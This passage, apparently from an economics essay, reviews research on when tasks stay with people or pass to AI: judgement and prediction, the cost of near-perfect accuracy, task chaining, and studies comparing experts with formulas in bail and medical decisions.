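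The basic model makes this look harder than it would often be, because it assumes that people forget the payoffs as soon as they have acted. A surgeon who had worked out when to operate would have to work it out again for the next patient. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but in practice surgeons learn from past cases and hospitals keep records of them. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) drops the assumption and lets decision-makers discover payoffs through experience.

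### Why the most complex cases may suit a machine

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the most complex tasks may be "more, not less, amenable to automation", although economists often assume that people will keep them. When people can't tell which situation they are in, they can't do better than a sensible default, which a machine can carry out just as well. For example, if a patient's symptoms fit a dozen rare diseases that no test can separate, and the best anyone can do is give fluids and watch for changes, a program could order that.

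The argument depends on the person knowing no more about the state than the machine does. In the model, the machine is the only source of predictions. A doctor who can narrow down the diseases by asking about a recent holiday has contextual information, so this case belongs in the middle group.

The machine must also detect when it cannot tell the states apart. If it misclassifies one of these cases as a frequent state in which operating is best, it will operate without anyone having judged whether it should, and the average payoff will be 4 instead of the default's 6. In many organisations, the default for an unclear case is to call an expert, so the automation is only partial.

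*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* gives people's limited attention as a different reason for leaving decisions to machines. In its model, the more kinds of decision a person monitors, the worse they become at noticing hidden costs in each. The person does best to watch the kinds where a hidden cost or opportunity would matter most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some decisions that the person would have made better. If the high-stakes kinds become more common, the person should concentrate on fewer of them and leave more kinds to the machine.

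### Can machines supply judgement?

Whether the middle group needs a person depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote to the 2019 chapter, that "only humans can do judgment". Agrawal and colleagues defended it by arguing that AI could not then infer the payoffs people have in mind. Their argument was about the technology of 2017, and they accept in the same chapter that organisations can encode judgement once they have it.

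The assumption also combines a patient's preferences with their implications for a decision. A dislike of hospitals has to come from the patient, but a machine might work out what that dislike implies for a choice between surgery and tablets by asking questions or by studying what similar patients chose.

Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, argued more firmly that judgement "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". In Prat's example, a university uses AI to predict applicants' grades but does not know how much admitting applicants with high grades helps its long-term reputation and finances, which depend on what its graduates go on to do. People also respond to the algorithm. University applicants learn what it rewards and bank fraudsters change their methods, so the institution has to judge how they will behave under a system that has not yet produced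 any data.

These obstacles make it hard to learn payoffs from records, but they affect people as well. An admissions officer also does not know what an applicant will contribute to the university's reputation in thirty years. Prat recommends theory and qualitative research, which might help the university choose its goals, which it could then program. The example shows that judgement can be hard, but not that a person has to exercise it afresh for every applicant.

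In the conclusion of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the three economists had already described how machines might learn judgement. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the decision becomes data, and after enough such cases the machine may be able to predict when the cost will arise. They name three limits. Some events are too rare to learn from, some people will refuse to share information, and workers may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them. The paper defines judgement as an intervention nobody can describe in advance, so whatever a machine learns to predict stops counting as judgement. It is then true by definition that only people supply judgement, but we can't infer from it how much of the task is left for them.

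The economists have since put the point in different ways. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), an interview, Agrawal says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. In another interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb is more open to the idea that machines could learn judgement, saying that "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment". He credits this idea to Prat's comment, although the comment argues nearly the opposite. Goldfarb adds that the data may never be sufficient, that tastes change, and that nobody sees what would have happened if they had acted differently. He agrees with one of the hosts that people have this last problem too. He thinks people will still be needed in the end because machines built to help them must find out what they want.

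Current AI systems already learn payoffs in a limited sense. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats this as a way of building preferences into a machine during training. The alternative is to train the machine only to predict probabilities and account for the losses from errors afterwards, as the bank did with its 10 per cent threshold. Neither method needs a person to decide each case.

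Gans finds that, under certain conditions, applying the costs after prediction is at least as good for every decision as building them into training. Suppose some payments have a 5 per cent chance of fraud and others 30 per cent. A system trained with the costs built in may give both kinds nearly the same score, and changing the threshold later cannot separate them. It is therefore safer to keep prediction separate from the costs if the costs may change or users disagree about them. Building them in can be better when people find it hard to turn probabilities into decisions, but a system that has learned the wrong preferences may then act on them more effectively. Goldfarb notes in the interview that an organisation choosing a supplier's model hands over part of its judgement to that supplier.

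A machine could replace the person in the middle group without inferring payoffs perfectly. Suppose it picks the better action without delay and with probability a, whichever action that is. With the payoffs used above, it gets 2.4 + 5.2a on average, which matches the person's 6.84 when a is about 85 per cent. If the payoff from a mistaken operation were −20 instead of 0, the machine would need an accuracy of about 96 per cent. The comparison favours the person somewhat, since people in the model are slow but never wrong. None of these works measures how accurately a current system infers payoffs in a real task, so they do not settle whether one would reach these levels, but they give no reason to think every task requires a human judge.

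In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) separates judgement from evaluation, by which he means assessing something against a criterion. Jev is a commercial model that returns decisions with probabilities for other software to act on, and Hill asks what happens if such evaluations become very cheap. A hospital could check every referral against twenty criteria instead of sampling a few, but someone would still have to decide which criteria matter and whether the results justify acting. Extra evaluations may also add little. Hill cites a study in which nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. The distinction is helpful, but an organisation can choose the criteria once for thousands of cases, and full automation allows for that.

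*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* argues for human involvement because automation fixes judgement in advance, while a person can adapt to each case. It models work that improves in steps, such as designing a product, and stops when nobody can see a further improvement. If a person spots the next improvement with probability 0.8, they will make 0.8/0.2 = 4 improvements on average. An automated system with a probability of 0.72 will make about 2.6, so a 10 per cent disadvantage at each step reduces the average number of improvements by more than a third.

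Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better AI tools could make full automation less attractive, because they make a flexible person more productive. But they assume that the machine is inflexible without measuring this, and in their model better tools help only the person. If the same advances also made automated systems more accurate or adaptable, full automation could become more attractive.

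## An economic model of the cost of near-perfect accuracy

Even when a task needs no human judgement, a firm may keep people on it because an algorithm accurate enough to work alone would cost more than their wages. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to buy. It can buy no system, buy one that makes no more mistakes than its workers do, or buy a less accurate one and have people do the remaining work. They argue that the last option is often the cheapest, and that it will often remain so in the long run.

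They apply the model to tasks that involve looking at things, and "full automation" has a narrow meaning in their results. They divide each task into a visual part, which computer vision can take over, and other work, which it can't. If a fraction δ of the labour is visual and the AI saves a fraction r of that, the firm pays

total cost = labour cost × [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r)] + AI cost

Suppose a clinic spends $100 on labour for each patient, $60 of it on reading X-rays. An AI system that saves 90 per cent of the X-ray labour leaves $6 of that labour and $40 of other work. Li and colleagues call it full automation when r, the share of X-ray labour saved, reaches 1, but the clinic would still pay for the $40 of other work, so the diagnosis as a whole would be only partly automated.

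### Why each gain in accuracy costs more

AI models improve predictably as developers add training data, training steps (rounds of adjusting the model) and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but each addition helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues measure a system's error by its cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q if the system gives the right answer a probability of q. The loss is 1.39 when q is 0.25, 0.11 when q is 0.9, and zero when q is 1, meaning the system is certain of the right answer.

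To find out how fast loss falls, they took an image model and trained it further on new sets of pictures, a process called fine-tuning. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, the number of pictures from 13 to 1,300 per category, and the size of the model from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. They then fitted this formula to 4,000 observations:

loss = eᵏ × (α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G)

D is the number of training pictures, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. For two categories, β/Tᵇ is 9.03/T⁰·⁴⁰. Halving this part of the loss takes 5.7 times as many steps, and halving it again takes 32 times the original number.

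The cost of training is proportional to the number of training steps times the number of parameters (T × M), so it can rise quickly. Li and colleagues compare a small system (25,000 pictures, 200,000 steps and 250,000 parameters) with a medium one (100,000 pictures, a million steps and 5 million parameters). The medium system needs four times the data and costs 100 times as much to train. For a two-way choice, it raises the share of the visual work that the AI can do from 80 to 91 per cent.

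The firm also has costs that do not depend on accuracy. Li and colleagues estimate these at $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, or about $3.5 million over an assumed life of five years. The figures are adjusted for inflation and come from a single IBM project that involved forecasting, not vision, so the true cost for a given vision task could be very different.

The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish over the range it covered, where the formula fits well, but weaker evidence about the last stretch before near-perfect accuracy. The constant G in such formulas usually represents error that no amount of training can remove. Here it came out slightly negative, so the formula sets no lower limit above zero on the error. The two-way comparison above also assumes at least 25,000 pictures, while the largest two-way training set in the experiment had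 2,600. Li and colleagues warn against extrapolating the formula far beyond their data. They also mention in a footnote that very large models would easily reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. The cost of further accuracy may rise steeply, but a firm with enough work to automate could still reach near-perfect accuracy.

### Turning the AI's error into human work

To work out what accuracy is worth, the firm needs to know how much labour it saves. Li and colleagues start from the entropy of the task, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anybody has looked:

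H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Suppose a patch on an X-ray is equally likely to be pneumonia, a tumour, fluid or an old scar. The entropy of this four-way choice is −4 × ¼ × ln ¼ = ln 4, or 1.39. Three independent four-way choices have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of answers, and an entropy of ln 64, or 4.16. The number of combinations has multiplied by 16, but the entropy has only tripled, in line with the number of choices somebody has to make.

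Entropy is lower when some answers are more likely than others. If 90 per cent of patches were pneumonia and the other three causes shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 0.43 instead of 1.39. It is also lower when one answer gives information about another. If the first of the three choices always determined the other two, their combined entropy would be 1.39 instead of 4.16.

Li and colleagues assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. Without AI, the person has to bring it down from the entropy of the task, H_task, to the loss that corresponds to an ordinary worker's accuracy, H_req. With AI, the person starts from the AI's loss, H_AI. The share of the work that the AI saves is therefore

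r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

up to a maximum of 1. An appendix gives a fitted formula for converting accuracy into loss. The table applies it to the four-way choice, supposing that workers are right 95 per cent of the time.

| AI accuracy | AI loss | Share of work saved | Share left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 19% | 81% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 56% | 44% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 74% | 26% |
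| 90% | 0.45 | 91% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.35 | 100% | 0% |

The AI might settle the clear cases and pass the rest to a radiologist, which is case splitting, or it might narrow every case to a shortlist for the radiologist, which is decision support. The formula gives the same result for both if they remove the same amount of uncertainty.

Evidence linking entropy to time comes mainly from psychology. In the 1950s, Hick and Hyman found that people's reaction times in simple choice tasks rose linearly with entropy, and later researchers found similar patterns in reading and in decisions between two options. But the people in these studies worked unaided, and someone who receives an AI's answer has a different task because they have to decide whether to believe it.

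In the table, a person still does 9 per cent of the work when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. That is plausible if the AI's probabilities reliably show which cases are doubtful. If they don't, the person may have to check everything. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the work of checking, and of redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand, and a 4-minute check catches every mistake. The expected time with the AI is 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes, so half the work remains. Li and colleagues may therefore overstate the savings from partial automation, which would make the other two options look worse than they are.

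Their model also treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. The person finishes what the AI leaves undone, and together they reach exactly the accuracy the person would have reached alone. Partial automation can be the better option in this model only by being cheaper. The model therefore provides no evidence of synergy, although Li and colleagues sometimes describe the result as complementarity between people and AI.

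### How the firm chooses

The firm should keep improving the AI as long as the next improvement saves more in wages than it costs. Each further unit of performance saves the same amount, because every unit of uncertainty takes a person equally long to remove. The savings end once the AI is as accurate as an ordinary worker, since there is no labour left to save. The cost of each further unit starts low and rises increasingly fast. If it reaches the saving per unit before the AI is that accurate, the firm should stop there and leave the rest to people. If it stays below the saving until then, the firm should automate fully. In either case, the firm should buy the AI only if the total saving also covers the system's fixed cost.

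An invented example shows how the same system can lead to all three outcomes. Suppose the fixed cost is $3.5 million and each increase in the AI's share of the work has the cost shown below. The last three columns give the wages saved by firms that would otherwise spend $4 million, $10 million and $40 million on workers over the life of the system.

| AI's share of the work | Cost of this step | $4m in wages | $10m in wages | $40m in wages |
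|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | $0.2m | $2.0m | $5.0m | $20m |
| 50 to 75% | $0.3m | $1.0m | $2.5m | $10m |
| 75 to 90% | $0.5m | $0.6m | $1.5m | $6m |
| 90 to 100% | $3.0m | $0.4m | $1.0m | $4m |

The smallest firm should not buy a system, because even its best option, stopping at 90 per cent, would cost $4.5 million and save only $3.6 million. The middle firm should stop at 90 per cent, where it saves $9 million for the same $4.5 million. This partial automation is $4.5 million cheaper than having people do everything, while full automation would be only $2.5 million cheaper. The largest firm should automate fully, because even the last step saves more than it costs.

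The model assigns no value to accuracy beyond that of ordinary workers. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that better-than-human systems cost so much more that firms will find human-level systems worth buying first. This seems reasonable for sorting parcels, but a hospital might pay a good deal for a system that missed fewer tumours than its radiologists, and it might then automate fully even where wage savings alone would not justify it.

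### Estimates for 420 visual tasks

Li and colleagues calibrated the model with 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They took the tasks from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of which visual tasks are worth automating. To find out how accurate the AI would have to be, they surveyed 3,778 people through an online platform, asking how often workers make mistakes in a task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. They describe the respondents as domain experts, but the requirements were two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. They used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate visual decisions each task involves and how many possible answers each decision has, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

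When each firm builds its own systems, AI takes over work that accounts for 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual tasks, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. People keep the rest, mostly because few firms have enough of the same work to cover the fixed costs. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that 23 per cent of pay for visual tasks was worth automating. Allowing for partial automation is unlikely to explain a fall of more than half, so the estimate is probably sensitive to assumptions about costs.

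People usually do a larger share of the work in more complex tasks. The table shows the AI's share for the small and medium systems described earlier. The figures appear to be for a firm that tolerates no errors, so a firm that accepts some errors could give the AI more of the work.

| Possible answers | Small system | Medium system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 89% |
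| 500 | 35% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

The share rises slightly between 2 and 10 answers because extra answers also slow people down, which leaves more labour to save. Beyond 10 answers, the loss of accuracy outweighs this effect.

If firms in the same industry shared systems, AI would take over 24 per cent of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation of tasks such as inspecting bags for signs of tampering, which have few possible answers. For zoologists, identifying animals means choosing among about 260 categories, and AI would do 72 per cent of that work. It would do only 12 per cent of the work of estimating wildlife populations, which has a similar number of categories but involves ten separate decisions.

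### Sharing one system among many firms

The case for partial automation as a lasting outcome is much weaker when firms share systems. A supplier can spread the cost of developing one system over the many firms that use it. In the invented example, three firms with $10 million in wages each would together save $3 million from the last step, enough to pay for it. With a fourth firm, full automation would clearly be the best choice.

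Li and colleagues' estimates change in the same way. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared a system for each task, AI would do 96.7 per cent of visual work, measured by pay, and the average partly automated system would do 93.4 per cent of its task. If the whole economy shared a system for each task, AI's share of visual work would rise to 99.6 per cent, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues regard sharing within industries as realistic in the near future and treat the economy-wide figure as an upper bound.

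Partial automation is therefore the main form of automation only when firms build their own systems, and even then the most common choice is no automation. If systems were shared more widely, people would keep only a small share of visual work, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is the most prevalent and economically rational trajectory. People would still have plenty of work overall, since the visual work that AI took over would amount to less than 4 per cent of all American pay. That share is small because most work isn't visual, not because near-perfect accuracy is expensive.

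### Falling costs and accumulating data

Li and colleagues allow for computing to become cheaper during the life of a system, but they do not follow how a firm's choice changes as it replaces one system with the next. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows these changes for computer vision. It starts from how many American firms used computer vision in 2023 and assumes that the price of computing continues to fall at its current rate. By 2035, 23 per cent of firms, with 60 per cent of employment, would be using it. The paper estimates that scale explains about 63 per cent of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people, which agrees with the earlier finding that the amount of work matters a great deal.

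Data can also accumulate without anyone paying specifically to collect them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work produces data as a by-product, and the data make machines better at that work. Returns to data diminish in this model too, but the economy can still become fully automated. If the data from each task help only with that task, the outcome depends on how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. If replacement is difficult, the economy has to keep doing the tasks for which it has little data, so data on them build up and machines eventually take them over. If replacement is easy, production can concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the others indefinitely.

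Farboodi and colleagues prove that full automation is the long-run result if data from one task also help with others and chains of such spillovers connect all the tasks. This holds regardless of how easily tasks replace one another. Full automation would arrive slowly, though. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of time, for example, a share of 20 per cent in year 10 would fall to 10 per cent in year 40 and 5 per cent in year 160. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but for a long time people would do them more cheaply. Farboodi and colleagues therefore agree with Li and colleagues that cost can keep people employed after full automation has become possible, but they give a reason to doubt that diminishing returns make this permanent. Their result is theoretical and concerns an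 economy in the very long run, so it does not give a date for any real task.

Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to hold for language models, which also show diminishing returns, but their numbers may not apply. In their calculations, a vision system needs its own engineering team, labelled pictures and training for each task. Developers of language models train one model for many tasks and charge per query, so the cost is spread over many customers. Some firms will still have to pay to fine-tune the model or connect it to their records, but the firm-level estimate of 11 per cent is a poor guide to what they will find worthwhile.

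### Tasks whose parts depend on one another

Li and colleagues represent a task as a set of separate classifications. A delivery driver inspecting a van, for example, might judge whether each of 20 things, such as the oil and the lights, is working. They assume that each check has its own AI system and that errors in different checks are independent. If the driver gets 5 per cent of inspections wrong, each system can be wrong only about 0.25 per cent of the time for the 20 together to match the driver. This makes tasks with many parts expensive to automate. If errors tended to occur together, perhaps because some photographs of the van were too dark, the systems could be less accurate and still match the driver.

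A more serious problem for interacting sources is that entropy depends on the possible answers, not on how hard it is to get from the information to an answer. The earlier rule about an odd number of twenty sources is very hard to learn from cases, but it has only two possible answers, so its entropy is 0.69, the same as for judging whether a lamp is on. A formula fitted to photographs of objects would predict the same training cost for both. In the chest X-ray example, the model estimates the cost of automating the reading of the film, but it counts combining the film with the history as non-visual work, which it assumes people will keep doing. Its estimates are therefore weak evidence about the cost of automating a whole diagnosis.

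In two other recent models, the parts of a job affect one another and the firm moves towards automation in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who checks the output of AI. If the AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last, so adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking but makes failure more likely.

Suppose a data scientist has to analyse some data and then draft a report. Analysing by hand takes 5 minutes, checking any AI output takes 6, and the AI repeats failed attempts, with a new check each time. If the AI succeeds at 80 per cent of analyses, using it for the analysis alone takes an average of 6/0.8 = 7.5 minutes of checking, so the data scientist should do that step by hand. Now suppose the AI also drafts the report, with a 90 per cent success rate. Analysing by hand and checking the draft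 takes 5 + 6/0.9 = 11.7 minutes, while letting the AI do both steps and checking the combined output once per attempt takes 6/(0.8 × 0.9) = 8.3. The data scientist should therefore let the AI do the analysis too, even though doing that step by hand is faster when considered alone. This becomes worthwhile when the AI's success rate at analysis passes about 57 per cent, at which point the whole step moves to the AI at once.

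Data on how people use AI fit this prediction. Demirer and colleagues found that people tend to give AI adjacent steps, and that they are more likely to give it a particular kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model ordered the steps in one of their two datasets, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered. Neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the researchers could not measure, so chaining may not explain all of the clustering.

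In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a product's quality is the qualities of its parts multiplied together, and a worker freed from one part can spend more time on the others. Suppose a worker does two parts at a quality of 0.9 each, for a total of 0.81. If a machine takes over one part at only 0.85, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other to 0.98, the total rises to 0.83. Partial automation is then worthwhile even though the machine is worse than the worker at its part. Li and colleagues miss this benefit because they count only wages saved. The benefit lasts only while the worker has another part where the extra time is useful.

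Demirer and colleagues assume that every chain ends with a human check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why that check may remain expensive. The cost of running AI falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking depends on experts' wages and on how long an error can go unnoticed. A software test may reveal a mistake within seconds, while a missed tumour may take a year to show. If experts' wages rise faster than their checking speed, checking can even become more expensive as AI becomes cheaper. But once a firm has good evidence of how often a system is wrong, it can check only a sample of cases and accept the remaining errors, as it already does with its workers.

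## Experts compared with formulas in records of past decisions

Having a person check an algorithm's decisions improves them only if that person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. One way to find out is to compare experts' past decisions with what a formula would have decided in the same cases. Psychologists began doing this long before machine learning was common, and economists have since done it with records of hundreds of thousands of court cases and hospital visits.

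### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula makes better predictions from the same information, such as a patient's age, test results and an interviewer's rating. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining such information. In the clinical method, an expert thinks about the information and may discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

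Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies comparing experts with formulas in predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. On the count most favourable to formulas, they did substantially better in about 64 of the studies and experts did so in eight, with little difference in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

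These studies tested how well people combine information, not how well they collect it. A clinic that adopted a formula containing an interviewer's rating would still need the interviewer, so it would automate only part of the task.

### Why crude formulas do well

A formula does not need precise weights to beat an expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that even "improper" linear models did better than experts. The weights in a "proper" model fit past cases as closely as possible, while those in an improper model come from a cruder method, such as making them all equal. For example, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades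 and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48.

Equal weights work because the exact weights often matter very little. Suppose one measure should get twice the weight of another, and the two are unrelated and vary equally. Scores from the ideal formula will have a correlation of 0.95 with scores from equal weights. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figure rises to 0.98. Weights estimated from a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample, so they may do worse than equal weights on new cases. Another advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same file, while an expert may not.

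Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's simplest example, a formula that classes a couple as happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one set of data, it was right about all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones. The sample is tiny and no expert competed against the formula, but the example illustrates how little calculation may be needed once somebody has picked the right facts. Dawes thought that people were good at picking them and much worse at combining them.

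An additive formula can work well even when sources interact, if each source always shifts the answer in the same direction and only the size of the shift varies. In the chest X-ray example, an additive formula would get the size of a fever's effect wrong but would still put many patients in roughly the right order. It would do much worse if a fever raised the suspicion of cancer in some patients and lowered it in others. The old studies are therefore good evidence that experts gained little from interactions in the tasks psychologists examined, but they don't show that an additive formula could handle a task like driving.

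### When the record leaves out outcomes

Many records cover only some of the people experts made decisions about. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe how Pennsylvania decided whether to release prisoners on parole. A recommendation from prison staff went to a case analyst and then to an interviewer. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of no more than 0.06 with how parolees later behaved, while a formula using the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is also weak. But nobody could observe how the prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved on parole, so the comparison would have missed any skill the interviewers had at spotting the most dangerous ones. Dawes's admissions example has the same weakness, because the teachers rated only admitted students.

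This is called the selective labels problem, and it can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants are awaiting trial, and all of them look the same in the data given to the algorithm. The judge also sees them in court and releases the 60 who seem settled.

| How the defendant seems to the judge | Number | Would miss court if released | Decision | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
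| Settled | 60 | 6 | Release | 6 of 60 missed court |
| Likely to flee | 40 | 20 | Detain | None |

An algorithm that learns from the record will predict a 10 per cent risk for all 100 defendants. The judge will appear to have jailed 40 low-risk people for no reason, and releasing them will appear to add only four missed court dates, when the true number is 20. An analyst who relied on the record would therefore count the judge's good use of contextual information as a mistake. If the judge had instead detained people because of an irrelevant detail, such as their clothes, the analyst could underestimate how much better the algorithm would do.

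### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined 758,027 New York defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's current case, criminal record and age.

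Some of the judges' mistakes can be identified from the outcomes of released defendants alone. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear in court.

To compare judges with the algorithm more generally, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though the court assigns them similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a stricter judge releases 70 out of 100 similar defendants, of whom 12 miss court. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If nine of those 20 missed court, only nine of the remaining 70 did, so the algorithm would have released as many defendants as the stricter judge, with three fewer missing court. The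 outcomes in this comparison are all known because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges drew the additional defendants they jailed from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the riskiest.

The method can't evaluate an algorithm that releases people whom even lenient judges would jail. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to assume, for the study's best-known estimates, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On this assumption, the algorithm could reduce crime (which here includes failing to appear) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more crime. This assumption fails in the example with 100 defendants. The researchers still found gains when they allowed for the possibility that jailed defendants were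 riskier than they looked, but the percentages are less certain than the finding that judges ranked defendants poorly.

A model trained to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Judges may have departed from their usual pattern because of something they saw in court, but on the whole these departures made their decisions worse.

In a later study of New York judges, Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what the judges knew and wanted. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the estimate that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic prediction mistakes. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) uses this term for decisions that result from misestimating the risk of groups of defendants, given their recorded characteristics, so a judge who is merely stricter than others does not count as mistaken. Rambachan also found that replacing judges with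 an algorithm in the kinds of case where they made such mistakes would improve on the existing system. This would be case splitting based on where judges make mistakes instead of where the algorithm is confident.

### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) examines whether emergency doctors test the right patients for a heart attack. The main data came from nearly 250,000 visits to one large American hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk from the information available at the time, then compared this estimate with the doctor's decision to test and with what happened to the patient.

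The doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life gained, which is often considered good value in the United States. For the tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost more than $1 million per year gained. Financial incentives or fear of lawsuits might explain why doctors test too much, but they can't easily explain why the same doctors also test too little.

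Selective labels matter here too, because nobody knows what a test would have found in an untested patient. The doctor may have had a good reason not to test, such as an obvious alternative diagnosis or a patient who looked well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed untested patients after they left. Many of those with high predicted risk soon had serious heart problems or died, which suggests that the algorithm had not missed some reassuring sign that the doctors saw. They also compared shifts, since some teams test more than others and patients do not choose who is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die, while extra testing did not noticeably help low-risk patients.

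Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to prominent symptoms such as chest pain. The algorithm made better use of the many sources of information, while the doctors seem to have coped by ignoring many of them. This counts against the argument that people are needed when a task has many interacting sources. But the study covered only the decision whether to test, so it does not show that an algorithm could have taken the history, examined the patient and treated whatever it found.

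### The broken leg

Meehl also described the kind of case in which an expert should overrule a formula. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely predict that he will stay at home. The broken leg outweighs everything else, but the formula does not include it because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data.

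The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely had such clear evidence. Experts who overrule a formula because of weak impressions can easily do more harm than good. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes/no cases, and an expert overrules it in 100. In ten of those, the expert has evidence as clear as a broken leg, and the formula is wrong. In the other 90, the formula is right 80 per cent of the time. The expert corrects 10 + 18 = 28 mistakes but introduces 72, so the number of correct decisions falls from 800 to 756. If the expert had overruled the formula only in the ten clear cases, the number would have risen to 810.

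An organisation can deal with a known type of broken leg by adding it to the formula. This is harder when there are thousands of types, each very rare, that together may affect a substantial share of cases. People then have a lasting advantage if they can recognise a decisive fact that nobody thought to list. That advantage depends on how reliably they do so, which studies of actual overrides can measure.

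### What happens when people overrule

Frequent overrides don't show whether people are right or wrong. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical AI by authors with a commercial interest in the subject, cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of computer alerts about medication. The usual explanation is that the alerts are poor or that doctors are tired of them. Like Agrawal and colleagues, the paper proposes using overrides as training data. But if most overrides are mistakes, a system trained on them would learn those mistakes unless its developers also checked what happened to the patients.

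*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises several earlier studies that did look at outcomes. Managers who often overruled a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences in how much patients would benefit usually did not justify the decision. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

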